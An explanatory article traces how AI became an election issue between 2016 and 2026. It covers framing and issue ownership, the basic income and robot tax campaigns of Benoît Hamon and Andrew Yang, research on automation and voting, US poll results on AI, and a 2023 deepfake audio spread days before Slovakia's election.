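# How AI became an election issue: from job automation to safety, 2016 to 2026

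## How a technology becomes an election issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, translating or recognizing a face. Politicians began raising it with voters in the years after 2016, mostly as a threat to jobs. Over the next decade, candidates and parties in North America, Europe and East Asia also raised its connection to faked recordings, national growth, data centers and, by 2026, the danger that people might lose control of the most advanced systems. It is hard to establish whether any of this won votes. Worry about a technology, votes cast over it and laws passed about it can each increase without the others.

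### Opinions that move no votes

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). These figures measure people's positions, or what they think about AI, but not the issue's salience, or how much it weighs in their choice of candidate. For example, someone who wants strict rules for AI can still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

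A popular position can lose a candidate votes if its opponents are more willing to switch parties over it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters want stricter rules, and 10 of them would leave their usual party to get them. The other 300 want lighter rules, and 30 of them would switch. A candidate who sides with the majority gains 10 votes and loses 30. This may be why some politicians ignore popular positions.

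Even a salient issue changes no votes if voters think the candidates agree on it or cannot tell where the candidates stand. Party loyalty further limits an issue's effect. *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era* reports an experiment in which a prompt about an issue shifted the voting intentions of pure independents but not those of partisans. Opinions about AI can also change quickly, so a candidate who relies on an early poll may find that it no longer holds by election day. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and October 2026, while unfavorable views fell from 51% to 45%.

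### Framing: a diagnosis and a response

Politicians try to make an issue more salient by framing it, or presenting it as a particular kind of problem that calls for a particular kind of action. In *Framing*, a Danish translation of an influential 1993 article, Entman (2015) describes framing as selecting some parts of reality and emphasizing them in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy.

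Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain outcome and one that was a gamble. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths. Entman also cites surveys on AIDS, which are closer to politics. Most respondents backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question concerned civil liberties, and backed compulsory testing when it concerned public health. The effect is usually weaker in a campaign than in a laboratory, because rivals and journalists supply competing frames. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it changed anyone's thinking.

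In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) reduce the political framing of technology to a diagnosis and a response. They sort responses on AI and work into four groups. Compensation makes up for losses after they occur, training prepares workers for change, enablement speeds adoption through investment and infrastructure, and regulation or restriction governs how fast and on what terms firms may use the technology. Separating diagnosis from response is useful because two parties can share a fear but propose opposite remedies.

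Five framings of AI recur between 2016 and 2026. The oldest is that machines will take over work faster than people can find new work. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, released a report warning of the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, as Chueri and Törnberg recount. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Proposed responses range from universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult) to a robot tax (a levy on firms that replace workers with machines).

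A second framing concerns deepfakes, which are audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to show people saying or doing things they did not. In this framing, the problem is that voters will be unable to tell true from false. Navigator Research found that 72% of Americans were concerned about AI flooding the internet with fake content, including political advertisements. Lawmakers usually respond by banning deceptive material close to an election or requiring labels on it.

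Governments more often present AI as a matter of national growth. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a US government website, describes a race in which the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The response is to help the industry grow, including through faster federal permits for data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents present these buildings as a problem, arguing that they raise electricity bills and take up land and water while the profits go elsewhere. In 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, proposed a bill for a federal moratorium on new data centers.

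The loss-of-control framing starts from the possibility that companies will build machines nobody can restrain. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs" from building them, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a regulator is running, and create a new cabinet-level agency. Sanders has used three of the five framings within a year, so it is difficult to credit any one of them with a change in his support.

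### Frontier AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. The models that qualify change every few months, so a law needs a fixed test. California's 2025 law on frontier models set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training. This threshold is easy to check, but as training methods improve, a model below it can match an older one above it.

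Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, and most people in the field still treat it as hypothetical. The Sanders and Casar bill defines it more broadly, also covering systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

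The term has had an even wider official US meaning since late September 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter would meet that definition. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep the old term. The industry generally writes the hypothetical kind as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words, but the two sound the same when a candidate says them aloud.

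Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems build better AI systems, with less and less human work in between. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, and the successor does the same work faster. People who fear loss of control focus on this process because progress could become too fast for humans to check along the way. Some people in the industry share this fear. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of the process if nothing constrains it.

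### Who owns a new issue

Voters often think one party handles a particular issue better than its rivals, a reputation that political scientists call issue ownership. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that campaigns help set the criteria by which voters choose, and that candidates therefore stress the issues on which they have the advantage. In the United States, Republicans have long had the better reputation on national security and crime, and Democrats on education and the environment. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that the parties neither perform better nor offer more popular policies on the issues they own, but give those issues priority in lawmaking and spending when they hold power.

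A new issue is risky for parties because none of them owns it, meaning that voters don't yet see any one party as the best at handling it. A party that talks about AI makes the issue more salient to all voters, which helps its rival if they decide the rival would manage it better. Talking about AI may also divide the party's own supporters, for instance construction workers who want data centers and neighbors who do not. Research on digital policy reviewed by Chueri and Törnberg found that parties often avoid technological issues while ownership is unclear.

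In the United States, it was still unclear in 2026 which party owned AI as an issue. A Fox News (2026) poll in April had the Democrats slightly ahead on the issue. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll had the Republicans ahead by two points, and AI was the only issue on which they led (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). One week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage.

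| Poll, 2026 | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September (Rothschild) | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. Fox News recorded almost nobody without a preference, while in Navigator Research's poll, people who trusted neither party or were unsure outnumbered each party's supporters. On immigration, that group was only 20%. Many Americans apparently had no settled view of the parties on AI and gave one when a pollster required it. A lead in one month also doesn't mean that a party owns an issue. On the cost of living, the two parties were about level among US adults in February 2026, and by October the Democrats led by 38% to 27% among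 registered voters, according to Beaumont and Sanders (2026), in *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party*.

When parties take up a technology, they tend to fit it to the reputation they already have. HIIG's *European elections and digital policy* (2024), a Berlin research institute's comparison of German party programs, found that the Social Democrats linked AI to employees' rights, the Christian Democrats warned that regulation must not stifle innovation, and the Greens stressed human rights.

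### Where voters and money enter

A party's program is called a manifesto in much of Europe and a platform in the United States. A European manifesto is a list of promises by which a government can later be judged, or a starting point for coalition talks. American parties write national platforms every four years, but these do not bind candidates, who often ignore them. An American candidate's speeches and advertisements are therefore better evidence of what the candidate is offering.

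Most American candidates must first win a primary, an election in which voters choose a party's nominee. In a district that one party always wins, the primary in effect decides the seat, and because primary turnout is low, a few thousand motivated people or one well-funded advertising campaign can settle it. Citizens can also vote directly on a law or policy question through ballot measures, which many US states, counties and towns hold. There are no national ballot measures.

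Federal law limits how much a person may give to a candidate, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs must name their donors. Nonprofit "social welfare" organizations, which may take part in politics if it is not their primary activity, generally do not have to. When one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's public filings list the nonprofit but not the original donor. On AI, this money is split between industry-backed groups, which want light federal rules, and safety groups, which want stronger ones.

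Much of their disagreement is over preemption, a federal law or action that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state AI laws by statute. A president has less power to override them alone, but can sue states or attach conditions to federal money. Preemption can replace fifty sets of rules with one strict standard, or it can remove strict state rules and put little in their place. In early 2026, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Respondents were not asked whether states should lose the right to go further, so the result shows weaker support for preemption than it seems to.

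### Five measures of traction

A framing has traction when it has measurable success. Vote share is the most direct measure, but it is among the hardest to interpret because every result has many causes. Five weeks before the 2026 congressional elections, the Quinnipiac University Poll had Democrats ahead by 51% to 39%, so a Democrat could expect to do well with almost any message on AI. A fairer test compares candidates who used the framing with similar candidates of the same party who did not. Ballot measures remove the effect of candidates, but people may vote against a data center because of noise or taxes rather than AI.

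Polls that ask people to name or pick the most important issue come closer to measuring salience, but their rankings depend on the list of options. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may choose "the economy", and someone angry about a data center may choose "the cost of living", so the rankings can understate AI's influence. Questions about AI alone overstate it. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and job protection. It is easy to agree with this because the question does not ask respondents to weigh AI against other issues.

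Campaign spending mainly shows what donors care about. A company that faces expensive rules has reason to spend heavily even in a race where few voters think about AI, and its advertisements may be about immigration or health care. If they are, a win for its candidate would be little evidence of whether AI works as a campaign message.

Imitation by rivals is harder to dismiss as a sign that a technology has become an election issue, because politicians who copy an opponent's message risk losing their own seats over it. But two parties can also sound alike because they reacted separately to the same news, and one can borrow the other's words without adopting its policy. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar proposed outlawing superintelligence, and within weeks Trump had adopted nearly the same term as a slogan for American progress.

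Whether a bill becomes law doesn't by itself show whether a campaign message worked. Legislators can pass a law on a subject that few voters follow, under pressure from lobbyists or after a court ruling, and a popular bill can die in a chamber that the other party controls. A law is stronger evidence that the message worked if its sponsors first campaigned on it and won than if it was already being drafted or debated before the campaign began.

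## 2016 to 2022: basic income, robot taxes and the voters hit by automation

Swiss voters rejected basic income before any major candidate ran on it. On June 5, 2016, 76.9% voted against writing an unconditional income for everyone into the federal constitution. The text named no amount, but its sponsors suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. Some of them campaigned in robot costumes, arguing that people would need an income when machines did the work. The government said that even after redirecting wages and existing benefits into the scheme, it would need about 25 billion francs a year from spending cuts or new taxes.

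Interest in the idea continued in France after the defeat. By November 2016, basic income was in the programs of the French Green party's primary candidates and of two Socialists, one of whom would have limited it to people under 28, according to the online journal La Vie des idées (2016). The other Socialist, Benoît Hamon, made it the center of a presidential campaign. Andrew Yang did the same in the United States a year later. Both told voters that machines were about to take their jobs and offered a basic income as compensation.

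### Benoît Hamon in France, 2017

Hamon led the Socialist Party's left-wing rebels and had been education minister for a few months in 2014, until President François Hollande's government removed him for insubordination. He expected the digital revolution to make work "increasingly rare", according to *The French ponder 'joie de vivre' in a work-free future* (2017), and proposed paying every adult about €750 a month whether or not they worked.

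According to BIEN, an international basic income network, Hamon's website warned that digital technology could eliminate up to 3 million French jobs by 2025, at a time when a tenth of the workforce was already unemployed. Hamon also presented the payment as a way out of exhausting and insecure jobs, and wanted burnout to count as an occupational disease. People could therefore support his basic income without believing his forecast. French unemployment fell below 8% by 2025, so the mass unemployment many listeners would have pictured did not arrive. The forecast could still have been right, because it covered only the jobs that would disappear and not any new ones that might replace them.

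Hamon's robot tax, the more unusual proposal, would have made firms pay social contributions on all of their value added instead of on wages alone, according to Vice's *A French Presidential Candidate Wants to Tax Robots to Save Human Workers*. Value added is what remains of a firm's sales after it has paid other firms for materials and services, and it includes both wages and profits. Social contributions fund health care, pensions and family benefits. French employers pay them as a percentage of wages, so a firm that replaces a worker with a machine stops paying them for that worker.

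Suppose a firm has €1 million of value added, pays €700,000 of it in wages, and owes contributions of 30% on those wages, or €210,000. If machines take over half of the work and value added stays the same, wages fall to €350,000 and contributions to €105,000. A charge of 21% on all value added would collect €210,000 in both cases, so the firm would no longer save on contributions by automating.

With this design, nobody needs to define a robot or count the workers it replaced, but the tax also falls on profits unrelated to automation, such as those of a company with a famous brand. Hamon then exempted firms whose workforce was growing. *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017), a costing of his program by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, objects that the exemption would excuse a large share of the companies the tax was meant to reach. The think tank left the tax out of its totals because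 Hamon had not specified how to calculate it.

In the Socialist primary, Hamon led the first round on January 22, 2017 with 36.5%, against 31.9% for Manuel Valls, who had been Hollande's prime minister until December. Hamon won the runoff a week later with 58.7%. Basic income had become the main issue of the contest, according to The Irish Times, and AP's *Hamon wins French Socialists' presidential primary* credits it with lifting him from obscurity. But Milner's *Universal basic income and a tax on robots*, written between the two rounds, attributes his first-round lead mainly to disappointment with Hollande, whose labor law reform Hamon had opposed.

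Both explanations are plausible, since protest voters still had to pick a candidate and Hamon had the clearest new idea. But only about 2 million people chose to vote in the runoff of an unpopular governing party's primary, compared with some 36 million who cast valid votes in the first round of the presidential election.

Just after the primary, about 15% of voters supported Hamon, Vice reported. On April 23 he came fifth with 6.36%, or 2,291,288 votes, according to Fondation Robert Schuman's *Emmanuel Macron est le nouveau président de la République française* (2017). This was only 1.1 million more than he had received in the primary runoff. Left-wing voters could choose a stronger candidate, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who won 19.58%, and centrist Socialists could choose Emmanuel Macron, whom Valls endorsed. The result is also weak evidence of how voters viewed unconditional income, because Hamon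 had postponed it by then. He now proposed to start with a supplement for people on low incomes and to have a conference later plan how to extend it to everyone else.

### Andrew Yang in the United States, 2017 to 2020

Vice noted that in the 2016 American campaign Hillary Clinton called for investment in manufacturing and Donald Trump ignored automation. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, registered as a candidate for the Democratic nomination in November 2017 and campaigned mainly on automation. He blamed it for the loss of four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in Midwestern states that had helped elect Trump, and said truck drivers, shop assistants and call center workers would lose their jobs next. He warned on his website that one in three American workers was at risk of losing a job to new technology within 12 years.

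That figure is close to an upper estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey, which calculated in 2017 that up to a third of American workers might need to change occupation by 2030. Changing occupation is a smaller loss than having no work, and McKinsey's lower estimates were far below a third. It is too early to judge the prediction because the 12 years are not over.

In response, Yang proposed paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month. He said he called it the "Freedom Dividend" because the name tested better with voters than "universal basic income". People receiving certain benefits, such as food stamps, would have to choose between them and the dividend, so someone with $800 a month in such benefits would gain only $200 by switching.

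Most of the new tax revenue would come from a 10% value-added tax, which firms pay at each stage of production and largely pass on in prices. Yang preferred it to a tax on profits because companies such as Amazon could report small taxable profits despite large sales. If shops passed on the whole tax, someone who spent $120,000 a year on taxed goods would pay $12,000, the same as the dividend, and anyone who spent less would receive more than they paid. Hamon's robot tax had the same base, but shoppers would have noticed Yang's tax when they paid for their goods.

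His fundraising grew from about $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2019 to $2.8 million in the second, $9.9 million in the third and $16.5 million in the fourth, much of it in small donations. In that last quarter he raised more than Senator Amy Klobuchar, who took in about $11.4 million.

Yang's fundraising was good evidence that some people cared intensely about his message, but it was a poor guide to how many did, and he won few votes. In the Iowa caucuses of February 2020, about 5% of participants chose him in the first count. In most local meetings, a candidate needed 15% to stay in contention, so most of his supporters had to switch to someone else or go home, and he finished with 1%. In New Hampshire, where voters used ordinary ballots, he received 2.8% to Klobuchar's 19.7% and withdrew that night.

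Yang ran again in 2021, for mayor of New York City, with a much smaller plan to give about $2,000 a year to the half million poorest residents. He led early polls but finished fourth in the Democratic primary, with 12% of first-choice votes.

### What the payments would have cost

Hamon's basic income of €750 a month comes to €9,000 a year, and BIEN reports that he estimated the total cost at €300 billion. By simple multiplication, that would cover about 33 million people. France had 47.6 million registered voters, according to Tendance Ouest's *Résultats de l'élection présidentielle 2017* (2017), and paying all of them would have cost about €428 billion.

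To finance this, Hamon expected €24 billion from taxing individuals instead of households, €84 billion from closing tax loopholes and €80 billion from fighting tax evasion. The total of €188 billion was €112 billion short of his own estimate of the cost and €240 billion short of the higher one. He also suggested taxes on wealth and digital technology but did not say how much they would raise in total. He had promised to keep €94 billion of housing, family and social payments, so he could not save money by cutting those. By the time Institut Montaigne costed his presidential program, he expected only €11 billion from action against tax evasion and avoidance combined.

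Madec and Timbeau, economists at the French research institute OFCE, analyzed the reduced plan. For a single adult on a low income, the monthly payment followed a formula:

payment = €600 − 0.274 × gross monthly resources

Someone with no resources would receive €600, and someone with €1,000 would receive €326. The payment would reach zero at about €2,190. People between that level and roughly €2,800, or 1.9 times the minimum wage, would pay less income tax instead. Pensioners would receive nothing.

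By their estimate, 11.6 million households would benefit, at a gross cost of €51 billion a year. The payment would replace two existing supplements that cost about €15 billion, and counting other benefits as income would save around €6 billion more. That left a net cost of about €30 billion, close to Hamon's own figure. But this left out many people aged 18 to 24 who were still on their parents' tax returns, and including them raised the net cost to about €49 billion. Institut Montaigne estimated €36 billion to €42 billion. Hamon had therefore reduced the cost of his plan by more than four-fifths, mainly by no longer proposing to pay everyone.

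Even this sum was equal to two-thirds of what French income tax raised. Madec and Timbeau estimated that the payment would cut the poverty rate from 13.4% to 8.5% and raise living standards in the poorest tenth of households by 38% on average. They assumed that nobody would work more or less because of the payment, which is the point supporters and opponents of basic income disagree about most.

Yang's plan was larger. It would have paid $12,000 a year to about 235 million adult citizens, at a cost of about $2.8 trillion a year. His campaign expected $800 billion from the value-added tax, $500 billion to $600 billion from people giving up existing benefits, and $100 billion to $200 billion from lower spending on health care, prisons and homelessness. That left at least $1.2 trillion to come from other sources.

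Yang planned to cover most of the rest with $800 billion to $900 billion in revenue from economic growth, relying on a 2017 study for the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank. The study found that paying every adult $1,000 a month would make the economy about 12.6% larger after eight years if the government borrowed the money. If households paid for the program through taxes, the main version of the model showed no extra growth, and a version that allowed for poorer people spending a larger share of their income showed 2.6%. Yang was proposing to pay largely with taxes and savings, so he could not count on the growth that came from borrowing.

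| Plan | Monthly payment | Annual cost | Revenue and savings he named | Still to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamon, 2016 | €750 to every adult | €300 billion to €428 billion | €188 billion | €112 billion to €240 billion |
| Hamon, 2017 | Up to €600, falling with income | About €49 billion, net of replaced benefits | €10 billion from a business tax credit, plus the robot tax | Up to €39 billion |
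| Yang, 2019 | $1,000 to every adult citizen | $2.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion, before growth and further taxes |

The gross cost of a basic income overstates the burden on taxpayers, because most of them would get much of their money back through the payments. A couple who paid $20,000 more in tax and received $24,000 would be $4,000 better off. But the government would still have to collect the $20,000, and a candidate would have to defend the tax before anyone had received a payment.

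### How workers exposed to automation voted

Hamon and Yang assumed that people hurt by automation would want compensation and vote for whoever offered it. Researchers studying the same years found that many of them had moved to the political right instead.

Frey, Berger and Chen, in *Political Machinery* (2018), compared local labor markets across the United States. They estimated each area's exposure to robots based on which industries employed its residents and how many robots those industries had installed. They found that support for Trump was higher in the more exposed areas, even after accounting for import competition and jobs moving abroad. They calculated that if exposure had not grown in the years before the 2016 election, Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

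Even a small effect could have reversed the result, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Many other causes could have done the same. Comparing places also cannot show who changed their vote. In a town where companies had installed many robots, the new Trump voters may have been the displaced workers or neighbors who saw the town declining.

*Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individuals instead, using data from 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Current jobs are a misleading measure of exposure to robots, because someone who lost factory work to a robot may now have a job that no robot threatens. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labor market as it was before robots spread.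 They scored each person's exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher scores were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants and traditional cultural views.

In *The "Losers of Automation"* (2019), Im and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey data from 11 Western European countries. The association was strongest among people whose jobs were at risk of automation and who said they were just about managing on their income. These voters still had a job and a position to lose, which may be why a promise to restore the past appealed to them more than a promise of support after they had lost them.

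Other research supports part of what Hamon and Yang assumed. In *Automation and the Welfare State*, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) used surveys from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. They measured how routine each person's work was, since routine tasks are easier to automate. People in more routine jobs were more likely to want the government to reduce income differences. The link was stronger among people with higher incomes, who had more to lose.

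The two sets of findings conflict only if people vote according to their views on redistribution. A machine operator may want higher benefits and still choose a party for its position on immigration. Chueri and Törnberg point out in their review of this research that radical-right parties have reason to present economic insecurity as national decline and betrayal by elites. Several researchers have found that generous benefits did not keep exposed workers from drifting to the right, but the reason remains unexplained.

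People can also want redistribution without wanting a basic income. In *Automation and the Future of the Welfare State*, Dermont and Weisstanner (2020) analyzed a 2016 European survey that described a basic income and asked people whether they favored it. Workers at greater risk of automation were no more supportive than others. A worker worried about redundancy might prefer unemployment insurance linked to past wages, because a basic income pays the same amount to people who have lost a job and people who have never worked.

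None of these studies directly tests a campaign message, but Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) comes closest. In three survey experiments, she told some American workers about the current and future effects of automation on jobs, then compared their answers with those of workers who had not received the information. Those who received it became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, as Yang argued, but they did not move toward his response. They became no more supportive of welfare programs and no less hostile to trade and immigration. Repeating the message over a campaign of several months might have had more effect than a survey experiment that lasts minutes.

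### Why so few people voted for it

Yang may have struggled to win votes because job losses from automation were not yet visible, but this does not explain Hamon's result. When Yang withdrew in February 2020, American unemployment was about 3.5%, close to its lowest level in fifty years, and it was hard to persuade people that work was disappearing when employers were struggling to hire. When Hamon ran, French unemployment was about 10% and, as BIEN reported, 24% among people aged 15 to 24. Even in the United States, people in towns where robots had already replaced workers could see the losses, and they voted for Trump.

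Perhaps voters saw the job losses but blamed causes other than automation. *Misattributed Blame?* (Wu 2022) found in a survey from the 2016 US election that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor limits on immigration. Politicians in both parties encouraged this. At a Democratic debate in October 2019, Senator Elizabeth Warren answered a question on automation by saying that bad trade policy was the main reason for lost jobs. She was partly right, since economists attribute a substantial share of the decline in factory work to imports from China. Zhang's experiments suggest that correcting voters' beliefs about the cause would not have been enough.

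The cost of basic income clearly hurt Hamon. Valls, who had earlier shown interest in the idea himself, attacked its expense in the last debate of the primary. Milner observed that the press then focused on funding and lost interest in Hamon's wider argument about the future of work. Socialist primary voters still chose Hamon in the runoff four days later. The issue probably mattered more afterwards, when he had to explain to a wider public why his universal income was no longer universal.

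Polling suggests that Yang's own party liked the policy. In August 2020 the Pew Research Center asked Americans about paying all adult citizens $1,000 a month, and 45% were in favor and 54% against. Democrats and people who leaned toward them favored it by about two to one, though the pandemic had made cash payments more familiar by then. If two-thirds of the party supported Yang's main proposal, opposition to it cannot be the main reason that fewer than 3% of New Hampshire's Democratic primary voters chose him. Many Democrats wanted above all to defeat Trump and doubted that a newcomer could do it.

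A deeper objection is that people distrust cash as a replacement for work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tests this with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs assumes that a job provides pay and also purpose, company and status. The guaranteed income that would persuade someone to leave is then:

T* = M + (N<sub>W</sub> − N<sub>NW</sub>) / α

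Here M is the person's pay, N<sub>W</sub> is the value of everything else the job provides, N<sub>NW</sub> is the value of what the person would have instead without the job, and α is how much the person values extra money. If work offers much that free time cannot, the payment has to exceed the salary.

Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit their jobs for a hypothetical guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority said they would quit for 80%, and about three-quarters for 100%, which means that most people value their time outside the job more than what the job gives them besides pay. But a fifth refused even 120%, and the share was nearly the same among low and high earners. Refusal was most common, at 23%, among those who mainly valued their work for its purpose.

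The survey therefore offers only limited evidence that voters reject cash on principle, and clearer evidence that the size of the payment matters. Jacobs puts the median full-time salary in the United States at about $60,000. Yang's dividend of $1,000 a month would have replaced a fifth of that, which is a third of the lowest offer in the survey. A truck driver who believed Yang's forecast would have expected to lose the job and get back only a small part of the wage.

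### Whether Yang changed the debate without winning

Yang's defenders reply that an outsider's campaign shouldn't be judged by votes. He brought a policy few Americans had heard of into televised debates, and at least one rival drew on the same ideas. In September 2019 Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a candidate, proposed a robot tax under which large companies would pay five years of payroll taxes for each worker they replaced. He left the race later that month.

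The defenders' strongest evidence came after Yang withdrew. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, Republican Senator Mitt Romney called for sending $1,000 to every American adult. Congress soon approved payments of up to $1,200. In 2021 it also paid most parents up to $300 a month per child for six months. Dozens of American cities began small trials of guaranteed income. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung included a basic income in his 2022 presidential platform.

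Yang probably deserves little credit for this. Congress had already sent people checks in 2001 and 2008 to stimulate the economy. The 2020 payments compensated people for a government-ordered shutdown and excluded high earners. Democrats had been working on a larger child benefit for years, and its monthly payments stopped at the end of 2021 when Congress failed to renew them. Stockton, California, announced its trial, which became the model for many others, in 2017, before most people had heard of Yang. He probably made it easier for politicians to discuss regular cash payments, but none of these laws was a response to automation.

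Compensation also did not become the usual political answer to AI as the technology spread. By Chueri and Törnberg's count, it made up 2.3% of the responses that members of parliament proposed in speeches on AI and work between 2023 and 2026. The idea of a robot tax lasted somewhat better. Sanders, who in 2020 had preferred a federal job guarantee to a basic income, included a robot tax in his October 2025 report on AI and jobs.

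### Fear of AI and party choice in 2026

The workers who fear replacement in 2026 differ from those whom industrial robots displaced. In Jacobs' survey, conducted in June and July, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, including 40% of those in white-collar jobs and 29% of those in manual and service jobs. Younger workers were more worried than older ones.

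Jacobs, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, divided workers by whether they mainly valued their job for its pay, purpose, company or status. Fear of replacement was not significantly linked to an intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups. Jacobs asked people what they expected, whereas Anelli and colleagues estimated exposure to machines that companies had already installed, whatever people thought about them. This difference may explain why the survey results seem to contradict the research on robots. Jacobs also put right-wing and populist parties from four very different countries in a single category, which could hide an effect in one of them.

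Workers who expected AI to replace them were on average less pessimistic about its effect on their country's politics, which complicates the assumption that fear of losing a job makes people angry. Among these workers, 54% of those who valued their job mainly for status also thought AI would be good for the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who valued their job mainly for pay. Perhaps the workers who expected to be replaced also expected to move to a better job.

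By contrast, people who thought AI would damage employment and job quality across their industry were more pessimistic about its political effects, and in Britain they were more likely to believe that the rich and powerful had rigged the system. The reaction was stronger among those who valued work for something other than pay, as one would expect if a cash payment could not replace everything they feared losing. Jacobs questioned people only once, so people who already distrusted politics may also have taken a darker view of AI.

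Politicians cannot assume that white-collar workers will vote like the factory workers of 2016. White-collar workers are more likely to have a university degree, and in Jacobs' sample, people with a degree were considerably less likely to support right-wing or populist parties, whatever they expected AI to do to their jobs.

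## 2023 to 2026: deepfakes and the laws against them

Lawmakers in many places acted against deepfakes soon after the first alarming cases, whereas no national parliament adopted a basic income because of automation. The number of US states restricting deepfakes of candidates rose from five at the end of 2023 to 28 by the end of 2025. South Korea banned them for the last 90 days before a vote. Lawmakers passed these restrictions even though there is little evidence that a deepfake has ever changed the result of a national election.

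### A faked conversation in Slovakia, 2023

On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a two-minute, 13-second video began to spread online. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, who led the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. Voices resembling theirs discussed buying votes in Roma settlements. The conversation had never happened. Tódová said it was so stupid that she just laughed, according to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*.

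Politicians did much to spread the video. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on Telegram just after noon, and more than 13,000 people viewed it there. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, shared it on Facebook about three hours later. His posts drew around 50,000 of the more than 100,000 known views, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). People also shared the video in chain emails and private messages, which nobody could count.

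Denník N called the video a hoax 53 minutes after Marček's post, and the police issued a warning within the next hour. By then Slovakia's 48-hour campaign silence had begun, which restricted what politicians and the media could say about the election. The media regulator alerted the platforms, and some copies disappeared. Facebook labeled Marček's copy false but left it up, and Telegram also left the video online. In January 2024 a prosecutor refused Tódová's request for an investigation, seeing no crime.

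Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9%, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%. Some commentators called this the first election swung by deepfakes, because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that many distrustful Fico supporters refused to talk to pollsters. The exit polls are also poor evidence because pollsters conducted them two days after the video appeared, so they would already reflect any votes Šimečka lost because of it.

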